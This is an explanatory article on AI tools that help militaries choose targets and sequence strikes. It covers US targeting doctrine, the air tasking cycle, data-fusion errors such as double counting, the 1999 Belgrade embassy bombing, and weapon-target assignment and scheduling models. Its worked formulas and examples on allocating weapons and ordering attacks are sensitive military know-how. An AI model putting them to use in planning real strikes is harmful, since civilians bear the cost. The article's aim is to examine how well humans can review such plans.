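# AI systems that plan sequences of military strikes, and the human review of their plans

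## How militaries choose targets and plan strikes

Targeting means choosing what to attack, ranking the choices, and matching each one with a weapon or some other means of affecting it. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades, and the computers now do more of it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, describes what AI tools do inside the Maven Smart System, the best-known American targeting software. They merge intelligence from many sources, recognise objects in images, draft and compare courses of action (candidate plans for a commander), and help to synchronise the attacks of different units. The result is closer to a plan than to a list of targets, and a person still has to approve it. Whether that person can judge it properly in the time available depends on what approval involves, which in turn depends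 on how armed forces divided the work before the software arrived.

The United States has published much of its procedure. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines a target as an entity or object "considered for possible engagement or other actions". It may be a building, a vehicle, a person, an organisation or something virtual, and at this point nobody has decided to attack it. According to the publication, a target matters only so far as it enables something the enemy does that the commander needs to affect. The Air Force has since revised the publication to follow new joint doctrine, and its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) mentions 50 revised definitions and new requirements on civilian harm, so some of the older wording no longer holds.

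### The targeting cycle

Joint doctrine, which applies to all the American services, has six phases. They form a loop, and staffs often work on several at once.

The joint force commander, who leads every service's forces in an operation, first sets objectives that follow from national guidance. Intelligence analysts and targeteers (specialists in analysing targets) then study the enemy as a set of systems, such as an air-defence network or a fuel supply, and propose targets within them. In vetting, the wider national intelligence community checks the intelligence behind each target, such as whether a building really is a command post. In validation, the commander's staff check whether hitting the target would still serve the objective and whether the law of war allows it. They repeat this check until the attack takes place or the target comes off the list. The staff also keep a no-strike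 list and a list of restricted targets. They then assemble the remaining candidates into a single prioritised list for the commander.

Mistakes in this phase can be grave. FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* describes a 230-page Pentagon manual from 2016 on target development, which warns in bold type that a failure of due diligence can cause strategic damage. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and write that errors persist despite large staffs and rigorous processes.

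In the third phase, specialists work out which weapon would produce the effect the commander wants and how likely it is to succeed, a calculation the services call weaponeering. Closing a building for a week, for example, takes a different weapon from destroying what is inside it. If civilians are at risk, the staff may add a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the civilian deaths, injuries and damage the attack would cause.

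In the fourth phase, the commander approves all or part of the prioritised list, and operations staff assign forces and issue orders. In the fifth, the units that received the orders plan their own missions. They are also supposed to check the coordinates, the fuse settings and the angle at which the weapon should arrive, and to report any errors they find in the order. For a planned mission, the authority to release the weapon normally passes down to the operator, often a pilot, who must stay within the order and the rules of engagement (the directives on when and how forces may fight). In the last phase, analysts assess whether the attack had the intended effect, and their findings shape the next round of targeting.

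Military lawyers, called judge advocates in the United States, advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement in every phase of targeting, but the commander makes the decision. If the likely harm to civilians or political damage exceeds a national threshold, the authority to approve the attack may rest with someone above the joint force commander.

By the time a commander approves a target list, several groups of people have each made a judgement that the commander will not repeat. A commander who approves hundreds of targets relies on analysts to have vetted them and on weaponeers to have done their calculations.

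### Planned and emerging targets

Because this process takes time, the Air Force uses deliberate targeting for targets that staff can prepare and put into a scheduled order, and dynamic targeting for those that appear or change too late for that.

Work on a planned target may begin weeks or months ahead, because the Air Force wants analysis to start well before operations and to draw on peacetime files. A planned target may have no set time of attack. For example, staff may watch an ordinary building that becomes a target only when a particular person arrives, and keep a mission ready for that moment. Planned targets can also move, and the Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate (planned) targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones.

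For emerging targets, the sequence is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess, which soldiers call the kill chain. "Fix" means to identify the thing and establish its position precisely. Most of the review happens in the "target" step, when a small team has to match a weapon to the target, check the no-strike list, the law of war and the likely civilian harm, and obtain approval. The deliberate process spreads this work over days, but for emerging targets the whole chain may have to run in minutes. Commanders may also delegate approval, for instance to the chief of the operations floor.

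The Air Force acknowledges that crews may attack with whatever munition they are carrying, with less thought to fuses or the direction of attack, and with less protection. It lists civilian harm and fire on friendly troops among the risks that a commander must weigh against losing the target.

### The air tasking cycle

Deliberate targeting from the air follows a timetable. Its main product is the air tasking order, which sets out every mission for a 24-hour period. Detailed planning starts 72 hours before that period begins. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the stages as follows.

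| Stage | Hours before execution | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | A directive with the commander's priorities |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | The prioritised target list |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | The master air attack plan, which assigns and sequences aircraft |
| Production of the order | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order, with special instructions and airspace rules |
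| Execution | 0, lasting 24 hours | The flights, with changes as events require |
| Assessment | During and after | Reports on damage, which feed the next list |

A new order takes effect each day and each takes days to prepare, so a headquarters usually works on about five at once: one being assessed, one being flown and three at different stages of preparation.

The 72 hours are a custom, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace to the Vietnam War. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) gives a range of 44 to 96 hours and leaves the length to each theatre. Ground crews need part of the time to prepare aircraft, which may fly from distant bases. Planners spend much of the rest matching aircraft and weapons to targets. They choose a weapon for each target, then an aircraft that can carry it through the enemy's defences. That aircraft may need escorts and jamming,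 and all the aircraft need tankers and radio frequencies. Often the best match for one target takes an aircraft that another target needs, and the planners have to rework the plan.

The 72-hour cycle has frustrated commanders, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could shorten it without loss of quality or human judgement. One of them watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003, wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that were already on file but had newly become urgent. Dynamic targeting could not absorb them because headquarters hold back only a few aircraft for it. The two compare allocating aircraft to routing delivery vans, and they point out that staffs have built target lists in spreadsheets and slides that become inconsistent with one another, which itself risks killing the wrong people. These are fair points, but the system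 they propose does not yet exist, and their claim about quality is a forecast. Software could remove the copying between documents without weakening human review, but review could suffer if a shorter cycle also removed the pauses in which somebody notices a mistake.

### Five levels of output

"AI targeting" can refer to very different products, which can be sorted into five levels. One invented example, an enemy air-defence site that protects a bridge, illustrates all five.

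1. Detections. The software marks a shape in a satellite image as a probable radar and gives its position. It proposes no attack.
2. A target list. The software proposes five targets: the radar, two missile launchers, a command post and the bridge. A reviewer can judge each one separately.
3. A ranked list. The same five appear in order of importance, with the bridge at the top because the enemy's supplies cross it.
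4. A list paired with weapons. Each entry now has a suggested means of attack, such as a radar-homing missile for the radar and heavy guided bombs for the bridge.
5. An ordered plan that changes with events. One aircraft hits the radar at two in the morning, others hit the launchers three minutes later, and the bombers reach the bridge at twenty past. If the radar survives, the software holds the bombers back and proposes a new route or a new time.

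The bridge ranks highest but is struck last. The Air Force warns planners that sequencing "is not the same thing as priority". The radar's place in the plan depends on how its loss helps the other attacks. This is an interdependency, which means that the effect of striking one target depends on what happens to another. The rule that the radar must be knocked out before the bombers arrive is a precedence constraint. From here on, a strike plan means a set of linked attacks with weapons, times and an order, in which some steps depend on others. Only the fifth level produces one. A commander can delete an entry from a list of targets and weapons without changing the rest, so such a list is not a strike plan, though it can look very like one.

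In the American procedure, people produce the upper levels one after another. The prioritised target list belongs to the third level, and weaponeering takes it to the fourth. The master air attack plan and the tasking order make up the fifth, and officers on the operations floor revise them during the day of execution.

### Support systems, autonomous weapons and the loop

No system at any of the five levels fires a weapon. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision, which a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Georgia Tech (2026) cites nineteenth-century naval mines, which exploded on contact, as a crude early form. From the 1980s, operators could set the American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically.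 Most academic attention has gone to autonomous weapons and their possible successors, such as drone swarms. King (2024), in *Digital Targeting*, argues that this attention is disproportionate because armed forces have used AI mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting. David Deptula, the principal attack planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished for Task & Purpose, a military news site, between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

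A system with a human in the loop waits for a person to act before it proceeds, while a system with a human on the loop proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. If that person is slow, distracted or unsure, the attack goes ahead only in the second arrangement. American practice may be moving some way towards the second. In April 2026 the Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine to include "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a phrase quoted in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), on a software vendor's blog.

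A decision-support system by definition keeps a human in the loop, but this only means that a human gives the approval. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that people who formally hold the decision may not be involved enough or think critically enough about it. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, illustrates this with a fictional case. Software rates a man as a probable enemy fighter, and an analyst who has three minutes to review the evidence skips part of it and confirms the rating. The analyst is in the loop throughout. Because the case is fictional, it is not evidence of how often this happens.

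The fifth level also blurs the distinction between the two phrases. Suppose a commander approves a plan at midnight and the software reorders it at 3 a.m. If the new version needs a second approval, the commander is in the loop for the change. If it goes ahead unless someone objects, the commander was in the loop for the original plan but is only on the loop for the revised one.

### From judging targets to judging a plan

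A reviewer with a target list can check each entry separately for whether the identification is sound, whether the attack is lawful and how many civilians it might harm, so the work grows in proportion to the number of targets. A reviewer with a plan has to answer the same questions and also consider how the strikes affect one another. Five targets form ten pairs, any of which might involve a dependency, and can be struck in 120 different orders. The air tasking cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets, and 200 targets form 19,900 pairs. Most pairs will be unrelated, but someone has to identify the ones that are related.

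Removing a strike from the plan is also harder. If a lawyer objects to the strike on the radar, the commander cannot just cross it out, because the bombers would then fly towards working missiles. A delay early in the plan can also invalidate a later collateral damage estimate, since a bridge that is empty at twenty past two may be full of cars at eight. A plan can be bad even if every target in it is genuine and lawful, because a different order would have killed fewer people or because the whole plan depends on one doubtful first step.

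Human staffs have always given commanders plans with these properties. But the commander could ask the weaponeer why he or she chose a particular bomb, or ask the planner about the order of the strikes, and get an answer from someone who had weighed the alternatives. When software computes several levels of the plan in one pass, no one may have weighed them, and the commander may be the first person to consider how the parts fit together. It is unclear whether a reviewer in that position, with the time an operation allows, can find the fault in a plan whose targets all look right.

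## Published models: from surveillance data to linked targets

Armed forces keep the code of their targeting systems secret, but open research covers most of the steps from a sensor reading to a set of linked targets. Software finds objects in images, decides which reports concern the same object, follows that object over time and attaches a confidence score to its identity. Together these steps make up data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors and sources into one estimate of what is where. *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (2022) quotes the best-known definition, which comes from an American defence group called the Joint Directors of Laboratories and lists much the same steps. Analysts then link targets by working out what else the enemy would lose along with each object. Errors made during fusion carry over into this analysis, usually unmarked.

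### Detection, matching and tracking

Programs that search imagery for targets commonly use a convolutional neural network, which learns from labelled examples to recognise the pixel patterns of, say, a radar. The network gives each candidate a label, a position and a score between 0 and 1. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked, in conditions like those of the current war, that the label is right for nine in ten objects scored at 0.9. Airwars points out that these networks have trouble with some contexts and lighting, and that programs that look for unusual activity have trouble distinguishing threats from ordinary changes in the surroundings.

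Rare objects cause a further difficulty, because even a detector that is good by most standards can produce mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a satellite image is divided into 100,000 squares, 20 of which contain a radar. A detector finds 90% of the radars and raises a false alarm on one in a thousand empty squares. It will flag 18 squares that contain a radar and about 100 that don't, so a flagged square has roughly a 15% chance of containing a radar. Only further reports can show which flagged squares do.

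To use further reports, the software has to decide which of them concern the same object. It usually predicts where each known object should be by now and accepts reports that fall near enough to the prediction. When several reports could belong to several objects, it chooses the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. If a missile launcher and a bread lorry go under a bridge together and the software swaps them as they come out, it attaches the launcher's whole history to the lorry. The mistake is hard to see because every item in that history is accurate. The software also has to match data to people. In Airwars's fictional case, it matches a phone to a man through the register of SIM cards, which can show only who signed for the card.

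Tracking software repeatedly predicts an object's position and corrects the prediction with new reports. The standard method, the Kalman filter, takes a weighted average of the prediction and each new report, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. For example, if the software predicts that a vehicle is 1,000 metres along a road, with a typical error of 30 metres, and an equally precise report puts it at 1,050 metres, the estimate becomes 1,025 metres. If the errors in the prediction and the report are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error falls to about 21 metres.

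### How a confidence score goes wrong

The software can treat an object's identity in the same way, by means of Bayes' rule. The simplest form of the rule uses odds:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the claim is true ÷ chance of this report if it is false)*

Suppose analysts give a 10% chance that a certain shed houses a missile launcher, or odds of 1 to 9. An image detector then flags the shed. It flags 80% of sheds that house a launcher and 10% of those that do not, so a flag is eight times as likely if a launcher is there. The odds rise to 8 to 9, or about 47%. Then an allied intelligence service, whose reports are equally reliable, reports a launcher in the same shed. The odds rise to 64 to 9, or about 88%.

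If the ally was looking at the same satellite image, its report only repeats the first one, and the right answer is still 47%. Software that has no information about the shared source will multiply again, as if the report were new evidence.

| Matching reports received | Score if the software treats them as independent | Correct score if all rest on one image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
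| 2 | 88% | 47% |
| 3 | 98% | 47% |

An officer who requires 85% before nominating a target would nominate this shed based on a single picture. Nothing about the shed itself would reveal the mistake, so finding it would require knowing where the second report came from.

Engineers have long known about this problem, which they call double counting or rumour propagation. It can happen without anyone deliberately copying a report, because the same report can reach the fusion centre by two routes or loop back to the unit that sent it. According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), this eventually leads to overconfident and incorrect beliefs across the whole network.

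The problem can be corrected exactly by multiplying the two parties' odds and dividing by the odds based on the information they share. If the two services share only the starting estimate, this gives (8/9 × 8/9) ÷ 1/9, which is 64 to 9, as before. If they also share the image, the divisor is 8/9 and the answer is 8 to 9. But somebody must record the origins of every report through every exchange. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020), which deals with several sensors following moving targets, describes this record-keeping as usually requiring a lot of computation. Allies may face another obstacle, because a service that protects its sources may not want to reveal that its report came from a particular satellite.

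A common, more cautious alternative is covariance intersection, which takes a weighted average of the estimates and claims no more precision than the data can support even if the reports overlap completely. For the vehicle on the road, it would leave the typical error at 30 metres rather than reduce it to 21. If the reports are independent, though, the method discards information. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as often over-conservative and shows how to get a tighter estimate by using what is known about which parts of the problem are independent. That helps when engineers designed the network and know its structure, but less when the data come from a mixture of informants, intercepts and allied reports.

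Clues within a single report can overlap too. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a study in the *Naval Engineers Journal* that rejected a simple technique called naive Bayes for targeting because it treats speed, altitude and heading as independent. Most jets fly both fast and high, so a program that counts speed and altitude as separate signs of a military aircraft is partly counting the same sign twice. The study also rejected random forests, which combine the votes of many small decision rules, because their answers could not be explained. Airwars lists random forests among the methods that militaries use to identify people as fighters from their contacts. If both accounts are right, militaries are using a method that the study judged unfit for targeting for a closely related purpose, and they would struggle to find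 out whether its clues overlap.

The American commission on AI whose report King quotes wanted the intelligence agencies to automate each intelligence discipline and then fuse them all into one continuous pipeline. A single system could keep better records of where everything came from, but it would also create more ways for an old report to recirculate and be mistaken for new information.

### Why old records survive

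The standard defence against stale information about a moving object is to widen the software's estimate of where the object might be for as long as nobody detects it. *Modified Covariance Intersection for Data Fusion in Distributed Non-homogeneous Monitoring Systems Network* (2019) uses this method. If a lorry was last seen an hour ago, the software treats it as being anywhere within a large circle.

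A program that widens its uncertainty only for movement will leave a building's record unchanged for years, even though the building's use can change overnight. Suppose that eight years ago an analyst correctly recorded a 95% chance, or odds of 19 to 1, that a compound was military, and the database still gives that figure. New imagery shows something three times as likely to appear at a civilian site as at a military one. The odds fall to 19 to 3, which is still an 86% chance that the compound is military. This applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to an outdated figure, because the 95% should have drifted back towards the ordinary rate for such buildings as the years passed. Someone has to judge how fast the figure should drift before the software can adjust it. If other databases have copied the record, the program may also count each copy as a confirmation.

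The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade went wrong in much this way, without any AI. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), which its director gave to a congressional committee, the agency wanted to strike the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement directorate and had its street address but no coordinates. An officer tried to locate it using approximate map techniques meant for land navigation, and mistook the embassy, some 300 metres away, for the headquarters. Every database that listed the embassy still had it at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away, so the check for sensitive buildings nearby found none.

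CIA officials considered the target at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the position, so the nomination went forward with no warning about the method. Reviewers at the military headquarters then compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made for the target. The entry was copied from those same coordinates, and the director called the check circular. A separate CIA statement lists three organisations whose databases lacked the embassy's correct location, and their agreement was very weak evidence.

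Some American officials knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them. One intelligence officer, who had come across the nomination by chance, remembered that the directorate was a block away from the nominated building and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack. He was then away on a course. When he got through again, the aircraft was already on its way, and the people he spoke to thought he meant that the building was a different but still legitimate target. Even he did not suspect that it was an embassy. He was relying on his memory rather than the databases, which is probably why his was the only check that nearly worked.

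### Ranking targets by what their loss would do

Even if all the identifications are correct, the usual procedure for deciding which targets matter, scoring them one at a time, can go badly wrong.

An abstract network has three nodes, B, C and D, which carry supplies to users from a source that strikes cannot reach. B and C can each carry the entire flow. Whichever of them is working sends 60% directly to the users and 40% through D. The network's function is the share of supplies that arrives.

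| Nodes removed | Function lost |
|---|---|
| B | 0% |
| C | 0% |
| D | 40% |
| B and D | 40% |
| C and D | 40% |
| B and C | 100% |
| B, C and D | 100% |

A ranking of single targets puts D first and gives B and C a value of zero, while a ranking of sets puts B and C together first. If a planner with two aircraft takes the top two single targets, the result is D and either B or C, for a loss of 40%, when striking B and C would have stopped everything. Recalculating after each choice does not help, because after D is chosen, neither B nor C adds anything on its own. A program that picks the best next target one step at a time therefore never finds the pair.

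In the last row, the plan strikes all three nodes, but the attack on D achieves nothing more once B and C are gone. Any harm that attack does to people nearby is for no gain.

Attacking B achieves nothing unless C is also destroyed, so a reviewer who considers B alone might reject a sound plan. If the reviewer instead approves the pair and then removes C, perhaps because it is next to a school, the remaining attack destroys B for no benefit. Finding the best set of targets also takes far more work than ranking a list. Two hundred nodes form more than 1.3 million groups of three, and few people could check whether a program had found the best one.

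The idea is much older than the software. In *Air Force Instruction 14-207*, the U.S. Air Force tells analysts to look for vulnerabilities "as they relate to each other" and calls this target system analysis. Analysts work out how the parts of an enemy system depend on one another, what reserves and substitutes the enemy has, how soon it would feel a loss and how quickly it could make repairs. If the enemy can repair B in a week and the attack on C comes on the eighth day, the supplies never stop. A target's value therefore depends on the order and timing of the attacks, which is why scheduling matters.

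Older doctrine also had simpler tools. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) has an attachment on methods for determining the relative worth of targets. One of the easiest is an ordinal scale, which ranks targets first, second, third and so on. Such a scale cannot show that one target is worthless alone but decisive in combination with another.

### What the network leaves out

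The B, C and D example works because its diagram is correct by assumption. A real diagram is inferred from traffic, pictures, intercepts and old plans, with all the errors described above. Its arrows are often harder to establish than its nodes, since a photograph may show a pumping station but seldom shows what the station could replace in an emergency.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the enemy has a bypass, unknown to the analysts, that could fully replace both B and C. The expected loss from removing the pair then falls from 100% to 70%, or from 50% to 35% for each attack. The expected loss from removing D is still 40%, for one attack. A planner with other uses for the second aircraft should now prefer D, even if B, C and D were all identified correctly. A reviewer could confirm all three identifications and still miss the possible bypass.

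The enemy also responds. It loses nothing if only B is attacked, but it learns that C may be next and can move air defences there, build up stocks or start work on a bypass. The table of losses describes the network at one moment, so it starts to go out of date after the first attack.

Finally, civilians often depend on the same nodes. A power station may supply a radar, a hospital and the pumps for a town's water, and a program that measures only the loss of military function will ignore the hospital and the pumps. Redundancy can make this worse. If the army can draw power through either B or C, but the hospital's only line runs through B, removing B cuts off the hospital's supply while the army keeps its own. A careful collateral damage estimate could include the hospital, but only if someone has added its line to the diagram.

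### The dispute over effects-based operations

American officers argued about many of these points in the 2000s under the name effects-based operations, or EBO. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013), a history written from the Air Force's side, traces the idea to two officers who planned for the 1991 war against Iraq, John Warden and David Deptula. Warden regarded the enemy as a system held together by a few vital centres. Deptula put a column headed "effects" in his first attack plan and aimed to make Iraqi forces unable to operate, whether or not aircraft destroyed them. Aircraft struck about 150 sets of targets on the first day, and some power plant operators shut down their plants to avoid being bombed.

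US Joint Forces Command, which had a leading role in developing doctrine for all the services, later adopted the idea and added two techniques, operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis. Both used computer models to trace how an action against one part of an enemy society would affect the others. In August 2008 Marine General James Mattis, who had taken over the command, banned all three terms from its training and doctrine work.

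In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, Mattis told his staff why he rejected effects-based operations (EBO). Besides disliking the jargon, he argued that war has countless variables and an enemy with free will, so it is "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an action". In his view, EBO required knowledge of the enemy that nobody could have, and this requirement swelled headquarters and slowed decisions. He partly blamed EBO for Israel's poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006, when some Israeli officers had come to believe that precise air attacks on critical systems could paralyse an enemy with little or no need for ground troops. But he accepted that this kind of thinking had helped in targeting "closed systems" such as power grids, roads and railways, and he kept the analysis of nodes for targeting.

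The replies came quickly, and Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008) collects extracts from several. Two Air Force colonels, Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, called EBO combat proven and blamed Joint Forces Command for tying a useful idea to deterministic computer models that were supposed to make impossible predictions. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) likewise faulted the way the concept was applied. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, thought nothing in EBO was worth saving, although according to Air & Space Forces Magazine even he agreed that Warden and Deptula had been right to make targeting officers think about systems instead of single targets. The magazine also suggests that ground commanders opposed EBO because they saw it as a threat to their budgets, though the Air Force had a budget interest too, since it stood to gain.

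The most damaging objection, from a Small Wars Journal reader quoted by another, was that supporters credited every success to EBO in hindsight and blamed every failure on EBO done badly. Carpenter and Andrews's defence is open to this charge. Their main examples were the wars of 1991 and 1999, and the 1991 war ended with a ground offensive, so it cannot show what attacks on a system achieve by themselves. But the charge does not prove the idea false, and the Air Force never gave it up. By 2013 the Air Force was preparing new doctrine that presented the effects-based approach as a way of thinking, without the added software.

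The two sides were closer on the narrower matter of B, C and D than their language suggests. Both accepted the analysis of nodes in physical systems, but they disagreed about predictions of how leaders and societies would behave. Mattis's distinction between the two is useful but perhaps too neat, because people repair power grids and reroute trains, so a "closed" system stays closed only until they intervene. Since 2008, more data and faster computers may have weakened his complaint about missing knowledge, but they do not remove the enemy's freedom to respond.

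His distinction is still useful to anyone reviewing a machine-made plan. An engineer can test the claim that losing B and C will stop the fuel, and analysts can look for the result afterwards. Nobody has an equivalent test for the further claim that a fuel shortage will make a government negotiate, yet a network diagram can show both claims with the same kind of arrow.

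## Published models: from linked targets to an ordered plan

Once analysts have a set of linked targets, someone has to decide which weapon to assign to each target, and when to use it. The oldest published models only match weapons to targets. Later models add timing, shared aircraft and steps that must wait for others, and each addition makes the plan harder to compute and check.

### Pairing weapons with targets

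Researchers have studied the pairing since the 1950s as the weapon-target assignment problem. A planner has a stock of weapons of several types and a set of targets, each with a number for its value, and wants to leave as little value standing as possible. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the textbook form:

*minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (qᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)*

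*subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every i, where each xᵢⱼ is a whole number, zero or more*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | A type of weapon |
| j | A target |
| Vⱼ | The value of target j |
| Wᵢ | The number of weapons of type i in stock |
| pᵢⱼ | The chance that one weapon of type i destroys target j |
| qᵢⱼ | The chance that target j survives that weapon, which is 1 − pᵢⱼ |
| xᵢⱼ | The number of weapons of type i sent to target j, which is what the program chooses |
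| Σⱼ | Add up over all targets |
| Πᵢ | Multiply together over all types of weapon |

In an invented example, three identical weapons each have a 50% chance of destroying whichever of two targets they are sent to. One target is worth 10 points and the other 6. Sending two weapons to the 10-point target and one to the other leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.5 = 5.5 points, which is lower than for any other split. Sending all three to the 10-point target leaves 7.25, because the third weapon removes only 1.25 expected points there, compared with 3 at the other target.

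The formula multiplies the target's chances of surviving each weapon, which is correct only if the weapons fail independently. If two weapons rely on the same wrong coordinates, both will miss. Treating them as independent is the same mistake as counting one satellite image as two pieces of evidence.

The formula also adds up the targets' values separately, so each target's value stays fixed whatever happens to the others. It therefore cannot represent nodes B and C in the supply network described earlier, which were valuable targets only as a pair. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) write that most versions a computer can handle are based on the assumption that pairings do not affect one another. A program built on this assumption produces a list of targets paired with weapons, which is the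 fourth of the five levels of output and falls short of a strike plan.

### How large a problem a computer can solve

If each of 20 different weapons goes to exactly one of 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ possible assignments, or about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly three billion years to check them all. In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved the problem NP-complete. In practice this means nobody knows a method that will find the best answer quickly in every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

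Programs can still avoid most of the checking. In a technique called branch and bound, the program calculates a bound on the best result that any assignment in a family could reach, and discards the family if it already has something better. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no existing exact method could solve even a problem with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own programs solved problems with up to 80 of each exactly, and came very close to the best answer for 200 of each within seconds. The bounds also show a reviewer how far a quick answer could fall short of the best one, which earlier users of approximate methods had no way to know.

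The limit is now much higher. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, report a method that handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. So size alone is no longer a good reason to doubt a computed assignment, at least in the static version of the problem, where nothing changes and all the weapons are launched at once.

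### Time, shared resources and order

Researchers have extended the formula to reflect the fact that real attacks take place over hours. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) reviews versions that limit the number of weapons per target, penalise weapons for arriving at the wrong time, or let the chance of success decay over time. These additions multiply the choices, so that if planners divide a day into 15-minute slots, each possible pairing of a weapon with a target becomes 96, one for each slot.

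A full schedule gives every step a start time and restricts those times in several ways. A time window sets the earliest and latest start. A resource limit means that the steps under way at any moment can use no more tankers, jamming aircraft or crews than the force has. A precedence constraint such as "A before B" takes the form:

*start of B ≥ start of A + duration of A*

Suppose steps A, B and C each take 20 minutes and each need the force's only jamming aircraft, so no two can overlap. A must come before B. B must start by minute 30 and C by minute 50. Three orders put A before B, but in two of them (A, C, B and C, A, B) B starts at minute 40, which is too late. Only A, B, C works, and it has ten minutes to spare. If A starts 15 minutes late, no order works. A reviewer who looked at the steps separately would not see how little delay the plan allows.

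Civilian planners face the same structure when construction jobs share a crane and some must wait for others to finish. *On Branch-and-Price for Project Scheduling* (2025) surveys attempts to solve such schedules with column generation, which starts from a small set of promising pieces of a solution and adds others as they prove useful. Bertsimas and Paskov's method also uses column generation. But the survey presents evidence of why many column-generation programs perform poorly on project schedules, so the method's success with 10,000 targets is a poor guide to how large an *ordered* plan a program can solve exactly. For big plans, the software will probably return an answer that is good but not provably the best.

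### A plan with two steps

An abstract plan has two steps. Step 1 succeeds with probability 0.8. Step 2 succeeds with probability 0.9 if step 1 worked and 0.3 if it did not. Overall, the chance that step 2 succeeds is:

*(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78*

If a reviewer deletes step 1, the chance that the attack in step 2 achieves anything falls to 0.3, less than half what it was. The target, the weapon and the evidence identifying the target stay the same, but the reviewer has to judge the case for the attack again.

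Suppose the planners assign 100 points to success in step 2 and subtract 40 points for the expected harm to civilians, which the attack causes whether or not it succeeds. For simplicity, suppose also that step 1 causes no harm and has no value of its own.

| Version of the plan | Chance that step 2 succeeds | Expected harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, then step 2 regardless | 0.78 | 40 | 38 |
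| Step 2 alone | 0.30 | 40 | −10 |
| Step 1, then step 2 only if step 1 worked | 0.72 | 32 | 40 |

Deleting step 1 turns a plan worth carrying out into one that does more harm than good, by the planners' own figures. The conditional version in the last row has a slightly lower chance of success than the full plan but a better score, because it calls off step 2 in the one case in five where the harm outweighs the likely gain. A reviewer who saw only the 0.78 would not know this case existed. The conditional version requires someone to find out whether step 1 worked before the window for step 2 closes, which may be impossible.

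### Ways of computing a plan

Software can arrive at a plan by several routes, and a reviewer can learn different things from each.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | A numerical goal, written constraints and figures for every option | Which constraint rules out an alternative, or how much the alternative would cost |
| Search by simulation | A simulator that includes the enemy's responses | Recorded runs in which the plan worked or failed |
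| Reinforcement learning | A simulator, a reward and a great many practice runs | Scores for alternative moves, with little reasoning behind them |
| Language model alone | A description of the situation and the mission | Fluent reasons, which may not be the ones behind the plan |
| Language model with a solver | The same description, and a solver to do the calculation | The constraints it gave the solver, which a person can compare with the order |

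Optimisation gives a reviewer the most help in checking a plan. If an officer asks why step C can't go first, the program can put C first and report that B would then miss its window. The answer is reliable only if the constraints are accurate, and a real plan may have thousands of them. Some versions also do without a central calculation. In the auction methods that Autenrieb and Ostermann describe, each interceptor bids for targets and exchanges bids with its neighbours until the pairings settle. This works when communications are poor, but it does not guarantee the best answer.

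A program that searches by simulation runs a candidate plan many times through a model of the battle, with chance deciding the outcomes, then changes the plan and tries again. The simulator has to include the enemy's reactions, which General Mattis thought nobody could predict. The search can mislead even if the simulator is perfect. If the program tests 100 plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and runs each plan 100 times, the best score will typically be about 62% through luck alone. The program will then recommend that plan as having a 62% chance of success when its real chance is 50%. Fresh runs of the chosen plan would expose this error, and a reviewer can reasonably ask whether anyone has done them. They would not expose a fault in the simulator, because the same fault would affect every run.

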